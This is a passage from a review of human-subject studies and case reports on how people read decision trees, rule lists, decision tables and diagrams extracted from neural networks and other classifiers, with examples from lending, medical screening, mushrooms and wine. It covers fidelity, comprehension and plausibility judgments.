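| Wine | Hidden | 63.9% | 67% |

The estimates assume that participants were equally likely to misread the tree whether it was right or wrong. They are less meaningful when the tree was hidden, because participants could also have learned from the feedback. Every group saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show how well participants would have done with feedback alone.

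Even with the tree in view, the scores were 11 to 15 points below the 90% ceiling. The gap is surprisingly large for trees with at most eight leaves, since people in the animal survey classified 97.6% of cases correctly with trees of up to 11 leaves. Participants may have been tired or careless, as the session took 51 minutes on average and included 80 trials. They may also have stopped trusting the tree because feedback showed it was wrong in one case in ten, and so could have overruled it despite understanding it.

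Hiding the tree lowered scores by about 15 points for mushrooms and 11 for wine. In an earlier study, the researchers asked 24 students to think aloud as they worked. When the tree was hidden, the students tried to recall the questions and their thresholds in order, starting with the first. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the correct threshold was 0.72. An error like this can send the reader down the wrong branch, where remembering the rest of the tree is of little use.

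People who saw weights did not do significantly worse when the weights were hidden. For wine, they scored 72.3% from memory, compared with 63.9% for people who had seen the tree. But for mushrooms, when the explanation was in view, people who saw the tree scored 78.7%, compared with 65.6% for people who saw weights. The researchers point out that the mushroom data are less linear and that the mushroom tree was slightly smaller. Both copies agreed with the network on 90% of the cases, so it is hard to explain the gap by a difference in faithfulness. The gap suggests that people were better at using the tree than the weights, at least on these data.

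### Changing the network's output

The counterfactual results were much worse. For wine, only 26.8% of the edits people made after seeing the tree changed the network's output, compared with 43.6% after seeing the weights. For mushrooms, the researchers found no significant differences between the explanations.

Some of these failures were probably reading mistakes. In the think-aloud study, some students changed the attribute in the tree's first question. That sends the case down another branch, but the new branch may end in the same output. In the lending tree, for example, someone with a low income, unpaid debts and no home is still refused after a pay rise. Other students changed the attribute in the last question on the path, which usually works because the neighbouring leaf tends to have the opposite output. Some repeated a change they had made in an earlier trial.

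But people could also fail after reading the tree correctly. Suppose the lending tree has an income threshold of 30,000, while the network's is 34,000. If few applicants earn between the two, the tree's fidelity is still very high. The tree would approve an applicant who raises their income from 28,000 to 30,500, but the network would not. Participants in the think-aloud study were told to change the attribute as little as possible, which would tend to put the changed cases between the two thresholds.

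There is some evidence that this happened. People who saw the tree made smaller changes than those who saw weights. When the researchers simulated readers with a cognitive model, changes that went further past the threshold succeeded more often. In these simulations, crossing the tree's thresholds was very ineffective for wine. Rawshan and colleagues conclude that the boundaries in the explanations differed substantially from those of the networks.

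The 26.8% therefore can't be read as a measure of comprehensibility alone. To separate the two causes, researchers could score each change against both the tree and the network. A change that works on the tree but not on the network points to a fault in the extraction, while a change that fails on both more likely reflects the reader's mistake. The result also shows that a tree's fidelity on ordinary cases is a poor guide to how useful the tree is for deciding what to change.

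### The null effect of depth, and the people who failed the screening

The explanation's complexity had no significant effect on either task. The trees had a depth of either 2, with at most four leaves, or 3, with at most eight. The animal survey also found little effect on accuracy over a similar range. Each combination of dataset, explanation and complexity had only about 28 people on average, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Confalonieri and colleagues found more errors with more complex trees, but their largest trees had 21 to 30 questions, compared with at most seven here. The two results are compatible if accuracy falls only when trees have well over eight leaves.

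Choosing cases with a fixed fidelity of 90% also removed the usual reason to extract a deeper tree. In practice, a deeper tree would normally match the network more often, so its readers could score higher even if they found it harder to follow.

A further 300 people (47% of the 640 screened) failed what the researchers call a straightforward comprehension screening, and the results exclude their data. The screening included questions about the interface and the explanations, so the experiment measures how well people use a small tree once they have shown that they can read one. The average for the general public would probably be lower. If the tree group for mushrooms had included the same share of people who failed, and they had guessed every answer, the group's score with the tree in view would have been about 65% instead of 78.7%.

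### Trees that describe a controller

Researchers have also tested trees that describe policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation, such as a rule for when to change lanes. These studies are easy to mistake for studies of extraction, because the project often involves a neural network even when the tree is not a copy of it.

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a differentiable decision tree directly by trial and error. Each question in the tree combined several attributes and had a gradual boundary. To make the tree readable, the researchers kept only the attribute with the largest weight in each question and turned the boundary into a sharp threshold. The readable tree was therefore a simplified version of another tree, not of a separate network.

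Fifteen people used this tree, a rule list and a small network to predict how a policy for balancing a pole on a cart would act in five situations. They were significantly faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both more highly. The researchers had simplified the network's weights to make the calculation less frustrating, and participants said they would have given up on the original network. The hypotheses concerned time and ratings, so the study offers little evidence on whether people predicted the actions correctly.

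The simplification barely affected the pole-balancing tree, whose average reward fell from 500 to 499.5. In a spacecraft-landing game, however, it reduced the reward from 97.9 to −88, so readers could have understood the simplified tree perfectly and still known very little about the policy that had learned to land.

In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) tested 231 people on a policy for driving a simulated car. Each person saw the policy as a tree, a written description, a simplified and indented description, or a program. The tree came from a collection that people had written by hand, so it was not extracted from a neural network either.

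Participants watched short videos and predicted what the car would do next. People with the tree got an estimated 1.3 more of the four questions right than those with the simplified text, and 1.1 more than those with the ordinary text. But people rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree. People with little computing experience also had better prediction scores with the simplified text than with the tree. These scores took account of their confidence and how much they improved after seeing the explanation.

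Of these policy studies, only *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) used a tree that copied a trained network, which played the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers fitted the tree to a record of the situations the network met and the actions it took. Fifty people used the tree to predict actions in four situations and rated how much they trusted it. The appendix charts their answers, times and ratings but doesn't give the share of correct predictions.

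The experiment is hard to interpret for other reasons too. The tree tests 16 numerical features that another part of the network extracted from the screen, and these have no clear meaning. A reader can check whether feature 13 is above 0.81 without learning anything about ghosts or pellets. The appendix gives values for only features 2, 4 and 12 in the four questions, but the printed tree starts with feature 13, so nobody could work out the right answers from that information alone. The researchers also cut the printed tree to a depth of three to make it readable, but calculated fidelity for the full tree, so the fidelity of the tree that people read could be lower.

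Fidelity is also less informative for controllers than for one-off decisions such as loans, because each action affects the situations that follow. In the spacecraft game, Qian and colleagues used a tree and a logistic regression to copy the same network. The tree chose the same action as the network in 78% of situations, and the regression did so in 73%. But the tree earned 45.6% of the network's reward, while the regression earned 198.4%. Someone who understands such a tree may predict the next action well and still be wrong about whether the spacecraft lands.

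### How size grows with fidelity

An extracted tree usually has to be larger to match the network more closely. The table shows the highest fidelity that trees of different sizes can reach when copying the lending network, assuming that each question tests one attribute and all 16 kinds of applicant are equally common.

| Leaves | Kinds of applicant matched | Fidelity | Applicants the tree approves |
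|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 16 | 56% | Nobody |
| 2 | 11 of 16 | 69% | Those with a good income |
| 3 | 13 of 16 | 81% | Those with a good income and no debts |
| 5 | 15 of 16 | 94% | Also those with a low income, a home and a guarantor |
| 7 | 16 of 16 | 100% | Also those with a good income, debts, a home and a guarantor |

The first two questions raise fidelity by 25 points. Gaining the last 19 points takes another four questions and more than twice as many leaves. A fourth or sixth leaf wouldn't raise fidelity, because the questions about the home and the guarantor only help when the tree includes both.

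The Ms. Pac-Man tree is an example of these diminishing returns. One leaf, three questions from the top, covers 76,141 of the recorded situations. The network took the leaf's action in 75,899 of them (99.7%). Matching the network in the other 242 would take more questions below that leaf, which readers would have to look at even though they almost never matter.

However, adding questions to a tree doesn't always raise its fidelity. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) explain in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* that large trees can overfit when an extraction method has too few cases to choose the lower questions well. Their method, like Trepan, generates new cases at each node, and it had higher fidelity than two other ways of growing trees at every tree size they compared.

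A larger and more faithful tree isn't necessarily harder to use. Bastani and colleagues gave 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning a tree with 31 nodes and a much smaller rule list. Both were extracted from a random forest, which combines many trees, rather than from a neural network. The forest predicted the risk of diabetes, and the tree copied it with substantially higher fidelity than the list did. Confalonieri and colleagues report that the students answered at least as accurately with the tree as with the list, and that they had some difficulty with the list's conditional structure.

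### What someone learns from an unfaithful tree

For a model with two outputs, the calculation used for the mushroom and wine trees works at any level of fidelity. If F is the tree's fidelity and p is the share of cases in which the reader follows it correctly, then the reader's predictions match the network in this share of cases:

F × p + (1 − F) × (1 − p)

A reader who follows the three-leaf lending tree correctly 98% of the time would match the network's predictions in only about 80% of cases, because the tree's fidelity is 81%. The seven-leaf tree has a fidelity of 100%, so its readers would do better as long as they followed it correctly more than 80% of the time, which the animal survey suggests they would. Simplifying the tree from seven leaves to three would therefore make people worse at predicting the network, even though they would make fewer mistakes in following the tree.

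The same calculation supports Trepan Reloaded. If the classification results for both topics are pooled, people's predictions would have matched the network in about 84% of heart cases, up from 79% with ordinary Trepan, and in 88% of loan cases, up from 82%. For this task, the gain in readability easily outweighed the small loss of fidelity, provided that people were equally likely to misread either tree where it disagreed with the network.

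People want more than predictions from an extracted tree. Someone who fully understands the three-leaf tree still knows only one of the network's two routes to approval. They would say that a guarantor never makes a difference, and would tell a home owner with a low income and unpaid debts to earn more and pay off the debts, when finding a guarantor would be enough. They would have no reason to doubt this advice, since the tree doesn't show what it leaves out. Testing people only on the tree wouldn't reveal the problem either, so researchers need to check at least some answers against the network.

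A very simple tree can be faithful if the network behaves simply. One of the networks that Qian and colleagues trained to play Ms. Pac-Man took the same action in every recorded situation, and its tree was a single leaf with 100% fidelity. Anyone who read that tree would know how the network acted in all of those situations.

High fidelity doesn't guarantee that the tree's questions reflect how the model works, because different trees can give nearly the same outputs. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes model and checked how often the questions in matching positions were identical. With 2,000 generated cases per question, 52% were identical on average. With 20,000, 67% were, compared with 25% for an older method. Two doctors who study different trees may therefore understand the model differently, even if both read their trees correctly.

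## Ratings, preferences and judgments of plausibility

Researchers can ask people which of two models they find clearer or more convincing, instead of setting them tasks. The answers help show whether people would accept a model, which tasks don't measure. Acceptance matters because a hospital or bank is unlikely to use a model that its staff reject. But people can prefer a model that they use less well. In Tambwekar and colleagues' driving study, participants rated simplified text above the decision tree, although they used the tree better.

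A preference can differ from performance because it mixes several judgments. Someone may like a rule because it is easy to follow, agrees with what they know, or seems a satisfying explanation. Fürnkranz and colleagues call these qualities comprehensibility, justifiability and plausibility. They illustrate the difference with rules from an earlier study about the quality of living in cities. People gave high ratings to a rule that predicted a high quality of living for any city that had hosted the Summer Olympics, but low ratings to one that predicted it for cities with at least 22 companies or organisations and at least one music record made there. Both rules are easy to apply and predicted well, and neither contradicts what most people know about cities.

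### Students who compared trees and rules

Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 100 students to compare pairs of models from six learning algorithms, some producing trees and others rules. The models came from two small public datasets, one about employment contracts and the other about prescribing contact lenses. The researchers ranked the models with the analytic hierarchy process, which turns pairwise comparisons into a score for each option. Students found the trees more understandable than the rules.

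The effect of model size depended on the subject. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that students found smaller models more understandable for contact lenses but larger ones more understandable for employment contracts. Allahyari and Lavesson had expected students to know more about contracts than about lenses. They suggest that the extra steps and attributes may have helped people understand the decision when the subject was familiar. A model that classifies a job offer by pay alone could well seem incomplete to someone who also cares about hours and holidays.

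Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because people in the animal survey knew the subject well and still rated trees with more leaves as harder to understand. The two datasets also differed in ways other than familiarity. The students only compared the models, so the study can't show whether the larger ones helped anyone predict an outcome.

In a study by Kononenko (1993), medical experts also rejected rules from a tree-learning algorithm because the rules were too short. They preferred a display that listed the weight of every attribute and separated the evidence for a diagnosis from the evidence against it. Gamberger and Lavrač (2003) kept their rules short but listed "supporting factors" beside them. These are attributes that the rule doesn't need but that differ strongly between the groups being compared. Medical experts found the rules more plausible with these additions.

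### Three thousand judgments about rules

A short rule can separate two groups without describing either in much detail. Having a trunk is enough to identify an elephant, but a description would also include its size, tusks and ears. Fürnkranz and colleagues give a similar example from mushroom data. One learning method produced a rule that identifies 2,160 poisonous mushrooms by their foul smell. Another produced a rule with five conditions, including a white veil and closely spaced gills, that identifies 2,192. The smell rule is far easier to apply, but the researchers thought the longer rule looked more convincing.

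To test whether other people would agree, the researchers prepared 158 pairs of rules about traffic accidents, quality of living, film ratings and mushrooms. Each pair typically had a short rule and a longer one that covered a similar number of cases. They chose subjects that people would understand without being able to tell whether a rule was true. Over five experiments, they collected 2,958 judgments from 390 online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada. Participants first had to pass a quiz in which some rules differed only in the order of their conditions, so a careful reader should have had no preference between them.

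In the first experiment, people rated which rule in each pair was more plausible on a five-level scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. The researchers measured the effect of length with Kendall's τ, which compares judgments two at a time. It is the share of comparisons in which the larger difference in length went with the stronger preference for the longer rule, minus the share in which it went with the weaker preference.

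| Subject | Rule pairs | Judgments | Correlation between extra length and plausibility (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Quality of living | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |

People significantly preferred longer rules for quality of living and mushrooms, and had no significant preference for the other two topics. The results therefore don't support the assumption that people generally find shorter rules more plausible.

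The mushroom judgments are weaker evidence that people prefer longer rules because of their length. All 250 judgments concern the same ten pairs of rules, and the rules in a pair could differ in content as well as length. In one pair, the short rule classed a mushroom as edible if it smells of anise, while the longer rule had four conditions, covering the gills, stalk, ring and spores. Someone who distrusts smell as a guide to poison would choose the longer rule for its content, regardless of length.

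### Why a longer rule can seem more convincing

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested several explanations from psychology. The best known is the conjunction fallacy, which Tversky and Kahneman (1983) demonstrated with a description of Linda, a bright, outspoken woman concerned with social justice. 85% of participants thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That cannot be true, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

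Preferring a longer rule isn't always a mistake of this kind, because an extra condition can make a rule more accurate. In the lending example, the network approves five of the eight kinds of applicant who own a home, but all four kinds who own a home and have a guarantor, so it is right to trust the longer rule more. In the experiment, however, the two rules in most pairs were nearly equally accurate, so the extra conditions usually didn't have this benefit.

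Another possibility is that people misunderstand "and". If someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, the guests don't all have to be both. A reader who takes a rule's conditions this way would think that each added condition makes the rule cover more cases, when it makes the rule cover fewer. To check this, the researchers gave a new group the same rules but added quiz questions that people could answer only if they understood "and" in the logical sense. The correlation for quality of living fell from 0.20 to −0.03. For mushrooms it fell only from 0.37 to 0.28, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

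The added questions also raised the share of people excluded for failing the quiz, from 11% to 31% for quality of living and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. The remaining participants may have been more careful in general, so a better grasp of "and" may not be the only reason for the change. The failure rates also suggest that many people may misunderstand rules shown to the public.

In the third experiment, participants saw each film rule with its support (the number of films it applied to) and its confidence (the share of those films it predicted correctly). Confidence affected which rule they preferred (τ = 0.24), but support did not. In one pair, a rule about English-language films was right for 518 of 995 films (52%), and a rule restricted to those released in 2010 was right for 29 of 55 (53%). The margin of error for the smaller group is about 13 percentage points, so the one-point difference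 is not evidence that the second rule is more accurate. Software that prints only a percentage beside each extracted rule could therefore make rules based on a few cases look better than they are.

The researchers also asked other workers how relevant individual attributes and conditions were to the outcome, and compared the answers with the earlier preferences. Except for traffic accidents, people tended to prefer the rule whose most relevant condition was rated higher. A rule's highest relevance rating generally predicted preferences better than its average rating, which suggests that one convincing condition can make up for several weak ones. This may help explain the preference for longer rules, since a rule with more conditions has more chances to include a convincing one.

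The last experiment found no clear effect of recognition on plausibility. Psychologists have found that people who are asked which of two cities is larger tend to choose the one they have heard of. Longer rules might similarly seem more plausible because they are more likely to mention something familiar. The researchers estimated familiarity from the links between Wikipedia articles, but the correlations with plausibility were all close to zero. Links measure what readers recognise only indirectly, so recognition may still have an effect.

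Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, cover twenty biases that might affect how people read rules, along with ways to counter them. They take most of this from general psychology and call for experiments specific to machine learning models.

### Doctors and conditions that point the wrong way

Doctors have firmer expectations about medical rules than online workers have about rules for classifying mushrooms. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, studied rule lists that screened patients for early dementia, based mainly on their answers to two standard cognitive tests. Their algorithm, FOCL, often used an attribute in the wrong direction. For example, one rule classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of education, did not know the date and could not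 name a nearby street.

Conditions in the wrong direction arise partly because the algorithm chooses the later conditions in a rule from the few cases left, where a chance pattern can look informative. The researchers therefore added monotonicity constraints, which allow an attribute to count in only one direction. For example, more mistakes in recalling an address could count only as a sign of impairment. Accuracy hardly changed (90.7% with the constraints and 90.6% without). Without constraints, the average list had 4.65 conditions, 2.13 of them in the wrong direction. With constraints, it had 4.30, all in the expected direction.

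Two neurologists then read 16 lists of each kind and rated, from 0 to 10, how willing they would be to follow each one when screening patients.

| | Neurologist 1 | Neurologist 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating without constraints | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| Average rating with constraints | 5.56 | 2.38 |
| Strength of correlation with wrong-way conditions | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Strength of correlation with number of conditions | 0.21 | 0.02 |
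| Strength of correlation with number of rules | 0.28 | 0.01 |

Neurologist 1 had worked on the project for about a year and knew its aim, which could have influenced the ratings. Neurologist 2 had no connection with the project and still rated the constrained lists about two points higher on average. But that average was only 2.38 out of 10, so removing the wrong-way conditions was far from enough to make the rules acceptable to Neurologist 2.

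All the lists came from a procedure that keeps them short, so the neurologists saw little variation in size. The small correlations with size therefore don't show that size is unimportant to doctors. Pazzani and colleagues describe the results as evidence about comprehensibility, but the ratings are closer to judgments of plausibility because the neurologists never had to apply the rules.

A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (Pazzani et al., 2001), added a second medical problem, assessing the risk of intellectual disability. Experts were again more willing, on average, to use the constrained rules, which were at least as accurate as the others. The approach is still in use. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) describes a prostate cancer model constrained with expectations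 from a survey of clinical knowledge. One aim was to keep the model from predicting better survival for a worse cancer stage when everything else is the same.

### Financial rules that nearly everyone could read

Preferences can vary even when people seem to understand all the options. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, started with equations that predict loan defaults and fraudulent online purchases. These equations came directly from data, not from a neural network. The researchers simplified each one into four forms:

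- A **pruned equation** keeps only the attributes with the strongest effects, seven for loans and four for fraud.
- A **directional rule** lists which of these attributes should be high and which low, as in "predict fraud when the device shared count is high and purchase value is low".
- A **scorecard** gives points for each condition and flags the case if the total is high enough.
- A **tally** counts the conditions that hold. The loan tally, for example, flags a case when at least six of seven do, which makes it an m-of-n condition.

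The analysis covered 14 people who worked in finance or risk, three of whom also did AI research, and 20 other AI researchers. For every form, 92% to 100% of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction. Respondents rated all three simplified rules as easier to understand than the pruned equation. They also chose which form they would prefer to use in practice, once for loans and once for fraud.

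The table compares these choices with how closely each form agrees with the full equation. The researchers measured agreement with a version of Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the form and the equation rank all cases in the same order.

| Form | Chosen by finance staff | Chosen by AI researchers | Agreement, loans | Agreement, fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned equation | 14% | 10% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
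| Directional rule | 57% | 18% | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Scorecard or tally | 29% | 72% | 0.21 or 0.20 | 0.67 or 0.66 |

If people had chosen at random, the scorecard and tally together would have received half the votes, and the directional rule a quarter. Relative to chance, the finance staff therefore preferred the directional rule more strongly than the AI researchers preferred points. The finance group made only 28 choices, though, so the exact percentages could easily change in a larger study.

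The four forms may still differ in usability despite the near-perfect answers, because the question was only about the direction of an effect, which can be read directly from the directional rule. That rule gives no way to decide what to predict when some attributes point towards fraud and others away from it, whereas someone with the scorecard or tally can add up the points or conditions. A forward simulation task might therefore have shown much clearer differences between the forms.

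The AI researchers mostly chose the forms that matched the equation least. They couldn't have known this, because the survey gave no information about predictive performance. The fraud example shows how misleading an easy form can be. In the pruned equation, going from the lowest to the highest value of the shared internet address count multiplies the score by about 48, while changing the person's sex multiplies it by about 1.07. But the tally flags a purchase only if all four conditions hold, including that the sex indicator equals 1. Someone who reads the tally correctly would conclude that the system never flags people of the other sex, although the equation can flag them.

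### Whether plausibility should count in a model's favour

A high plausibility rating may only mean that a model agrees with what its readers already believe. This is a serious problem if the extracted tree is meant to show what a network does, because the network may do something experts would object to. Suppose a network for dementia screening treats not knowing the date as a sign of health in some patients. Neurologists would give a low rating to a faithful tree that included this condition. They would give a higher rating to a tree extracted with monotonicity constraints that excluded it, but the network would still misjudge the same patients.

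Pazzani and colleagues avoided this problem because they constrained the model that would make the decisions. Constraining an extracted model changes only the description of the network. Researchers who want the network to be consistent with medical knowledge have to constrain the network itself, as the prostate cancer researchers did with their prediction model.

Measuring fidelity only partly guards against choosing a tree that appeals to doctors but omits some of the network's behaviour. If the network behaves oddly for 2% of patients, a tree that leaves this out loses only about two points of fidelity, and an analyst might accept that loss to get a tree that doctors like. Pazzani and colleagues also reversed all their constraints, so that, for example, greater age could count only as evidence against dementia. The resulting rules were significantly less accurate but still right 88.1%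 of the time. A model can evidently get most cases right while seriously misleading readers about what matters.

A model that nobody accepts will not be used, however faithful it is. Neurologist 2 gave the unconstrained lists an average rating of 0.25, which amounts to a refusal. Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability* that clinical decisions rely heavily on established protocols, often written as rules, and that the adoption of machine learning in practice remains limited. Doctors have good reason to ignore a new rule that contradicts a protocol without explanation.

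This reply is convincing when the tree will replace the network, for example as a printed screening guide, because the tree's own accuracy then matters more than its fidelity and doctors have to be willing to follow it. It is much less convincing for an audit. If experts reject a faithful tree because confusion counts as a sign of health in it, the audit has worked and the network needs to change. Pazzani and colleagues accept that surprising conditions could be tolerable if accuracy required them, and could even lead to new insights. Reporting agreement with prior knowledge as a separate number is one way to keep the two purposes apart. *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective* (Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues, 2011) proposes a measure of justifiability for this, to be used alongside accuracy and comprehensibility.

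Plausibility is also a reasonable way to choose between models that fit equally well, of which there are often many. Murphy and Pazzani (1994) searched for every decision tree consistent with a set of 20 training examples and found more than 25,000, of which an average of 20 had five or fewer tests. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that people tend to trust rules whose conditions belong together, such as a city being a European capital of culture and having many book publishers. Some of them had earlier modified a rule learner to favour such combinations without a significant loss of accuracy.

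Even this use carries some risk for extracted models. In data on French departments, rules based on latitude and longitude separate the mainland from the overseas departments about as well as rules based on population and area. A tree that used location could therefore agree, on every existing department, with a network that relied on population. But a reader who used the tree to work out what the network would predict if a department's population doubled would get the wrong answer.

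## Case reports from credit scoring and expert review

Most participants in the experiments above were students or online workers, and many of the models were about animals, aliens or mushrooms. In case reports, which are closer to practice, researchers extract a model for a real problem, such as deciding who gets a loan, and describe how they or some professionals read it. These reports can show how large extracted models are and what professionals want to know about them. But they usually have no comparison group and no test of understanding, so they are weak evidence that professionals can use a model correctly.

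### Turning a credit network into a decision table

In *Using neural network rule extraction and decision tables for credit-risk evaluation*, Baesens, Setiono and colleagues (2003) extracted rules from networks that separate good loan applicants from bad ones, then converted the rules into decision tables. The data were a public German dataset and the records of two financial institutions in the Benelux countries, known as Bene1 and Bene2. In two papers from 2004, Mues and colleagues continued the work and reported these results for Neurorule, one of the extraction methods:

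| Data | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Rules | Columns in full table | Columns after merging and reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 77.84% | 77.25% | 4 | 6,600 | 11 |
| Bene1 | 71.85% | 71.85% | 6 | 192 | 14 |
| Bene2 | 74.09% | 74.13% | 7 | – | – |

The rules are about as accurate as the networks, but these figures don't measure fidelity. The accuracies are also modest. Since 70% of the German applicants are good credit risks, a single rule that accepts everyone would be right about 70% of the time.

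Neurorule prunes the network before extracting rules. The Bene1 records had 33 attributes, and the pruned network used seven. Six of these have two possible values in the rules and one has three, so the full decision table has 2⁶ × 3 = 192 columns. The researchers merged columns as in the lending table and tried every attribute order to find the smallest table, since the order affects the size. Merged tables of 11 and 14 columns are close in size to the largest trees in the animal survey, which had 11 leaves, so experiments on small models are relevant to at least some real ones.

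The evidence that lenders could use the tables is mostly an argument from their structure. Mues and colleagues point out that a single-hit table makes gaps and contradictions easy to spot and lets a reader work from top to bottom, skipping irrelevant questions. They expect this to be faster and less prone to error than checking rules one by one. Their example is an applicant who has little savings, wants a second-hand car and has been a client for more than three years. The table reaches "good" after four questions. Someone who reads the five refusal rules in order, leaving each at the first condition that fails, would check 7 to 12 conditions for the same applicant.

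That is a count of steps, like the proxy metrics discussed earlier, and no loan officer took part. The students in the 2011 experiment by Huysmans and colleagues did better with tables, but they were not lenders.

A loan officer might well have objected to the Bene1 table's content. One part covers applicants who want a second-hand car, have almost no savings, own no property and have been clients for three years or less. It classes them as good if their income is €719 or less, and bad if it is higher. (€719 is about 29,000 Belgian francs, which probably explains the odd threshold.) Mues and colleagues call the rules easy to interpret and don't comment on this income condition in either paper. The condition may reflect a real pattern in the bank's records, or it may be like the wrong-way conditions that made neurologists reject rules about dementia. Professional reviewers could have raised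 the question even without a comprehension test.

Researchers still sometimes rely on their own reading of the rules. *Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models* (2026) reports each rule's fidelity and interprets the rules as economically meaningful signs of financial distress. This interpretation helps judge whether the rules make sense, but specialists who already know the model are poor substitutes for a credit officer seeing it for the first time.

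### Decision diagrams

A decision diagram avoids the repeated questions of a tree or table by letting several branches lead to one shared question. Software builds it by merging identical subtrees and removing any question whose answers all lead to the same place. The lending rule needs six questions and seven leaves as a tree, but only four questions and two outcomes as a diagram:

1. Income above 30,000? If yes, go to 2. If no, go to 3.
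2. Unpaid debts? If no, approve. If yes, go to 3.
3. Owns a home? If no, refuse. If yes, go to 4.
4. Has a guarantor? If yes, approve. If no, refuse.

In *Decision diagrams in machine learning*, Mues and colleagues drew diagrams for six models extracted from the credit networks, three with Neurorule and three with Trepan. They searched for the attribute order that made each diagram smallest, then compared that diagram with a tree that used the same order.

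| Data and extraction method | Questions in diagram | Questions in matching tree |
|---|---|---|
| German, Neurorule | 7 | 14 |
| German, Trepan | 7 | 7 |
| Bene1, Neurorule | 8 | 12 |
| Bene1, Trepan | 14 | 29 |
| Bene2, Neurorule | 11 | 28 |
| Bene2, Trepan | 16 | 51 |

Some of these savings probably overstate the advantage of diagrams, because the order that keeps a diagram small may make a tree larger than it needs to be. In their other 2004 paper, Mues and colleagues used the order that made the table smallest, and the German tree and diagram then had eight questions each. If both papers used the same German rules, which seems likely, the best diagram saves one question compared with that tree, instead of seven. The saving for the Bene1 rules depends less on the order, since the tree has 12 questions in both papers and the diagram has eight or nine.

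The Trepan results also show that m-of-n conditions can make a tree look simpler than it is. Trepan's original tree for Bene2 had 17 nodes, but when the researchers rewrote its m-of-n conditions in terms of single attributes, the equivalent tree needed 51 questions.

The lending diagram has fewer questions on the page than the tree, but a reader still answers 2.625 on average for each applicant, the same as with the tree, so any gain in speed would have to come from having less to look through. The diagram may make explanations harder, because two routes lead to question 3, and a reader who has reached it can't tell from the page which answers came before, as they could in a tree. But it should be easier to check whether every home owner with a guarantor gets a loan, because the relevant questions appear only once.

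Mues and colleagues write that all six diagrams were concise enough to understand and apply easily. They acknowledge assuming that smaller diagrams are better. They propose testing how comfortable credit experts are with diagrams, how long the experts take to classify applicants and how often they make mistakes.

### Seven practitioners explore a loan model

In *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022), Yuan, Barr and colleagues observed professionals using SuRE, a program that extracts and displays rules. SuRE trains a random forest to copy a model's outputs and keeps the forest's rules that meet the user's limits on length, coverage and fidelity. It then selects a small set of these rules that covers most cases. The loan model in the study was apparently a support vector machine, which is also an opaque classifier, rather than a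 neural network.

The participants were three data scientists, three research scientists and a software engineer who worked for a bank, and none was a loan officer. After a tutorial and practice on diabetes data, they explored the loan rules while thinking aloud, aiming to summarize how the model behaved. Each session took 90 to 120 minutes. The researchers noted 63 questions that participants tried to answer and sorted 53 of them into seven types.

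| What the practitioners wanted to know | Questions |
|---|---|
| Which rules have a certain property or stand out | 11 |
| How an attribute affects the output | 11 |
| What leads to a given output | 10 |
| Which attributes matter most | 6 |
| What happens if a threshold changes | 6 |
| Whether a different set of rules, such as a simpler one, would describe the model | 6 |
| What leads to the model's errors | 3 |

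This list does not include forward simulation, the most common task in laboratory experiments, which here would mean predicting the output for a single applicant. This is partly because the researchers asked for a summary, and a clerk with a queue of applicants would have different questions. But it suggests that inspection tasks are closer than forward simulation to how people review a model.

The practitioners struggled most with "what if" questions. They often wanted to change a threshold or write their own rule, and SuRE didn't support either. A better display of the same rules wouldn't fully solve this, because the rules and the original model may disagree about the changed case, as in the wine experiment. The program would need to run that case through the original model. SuRE also only partly helped with questions about errors, because its rules describe the model's predictions and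 not its mistakes.

SuRE could show the rules as plain text, as an indented list or as a tree with a column for each attribute. People kept switching between these views, although Yuan and colleagues had expected them to settle on one. They used plain text to read the rules, the indented list to examine rules with the same first condition, and the tree for the widest range of tasks, including finding every rule that used a particular attribute. Experiments that give each person a single format can't detect the benefits of switching between formats.

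Participants almost never reasoned about more than two conditions at a time, even though some rules were longer. This is consistent with the animal survey, in which people correctly followed paths of up to seven questions, because following conditions one by one is easier than working out how they interact. The task may also have contributed, since a summary naturally focuses on individual attributes. Yuan and colleagues say it isn't known whether two or three conditions is a real limit of human reasoning.

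People who knew more about lending mostly used the rules to check their own hunches, while the others looked for whatever stood out. Someone who starts with a hunch may find the important rule sooner, or may stop as soon as a rule seems to confirm it. The study can't show which happened, because the researchers recorded how easily people could answer their questions with SuRE but reported no accuracy score for the answers. They did test 24 students on reading the tree view, and 233 of the 240 answers were correct, but those questions were about finding and reading particular rules.

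### Loan officers and a small tree

In *An Explanation Framework for Interpretable Credit Scoring*, Demajo, Vella and Dingli (2021) interviewed seven loan and risk officers at financial institutions in Malta. The officers read a tree with at most eight leaves, extracted from a model that combines many trees. The tree's fidelity to that model was about 90%.

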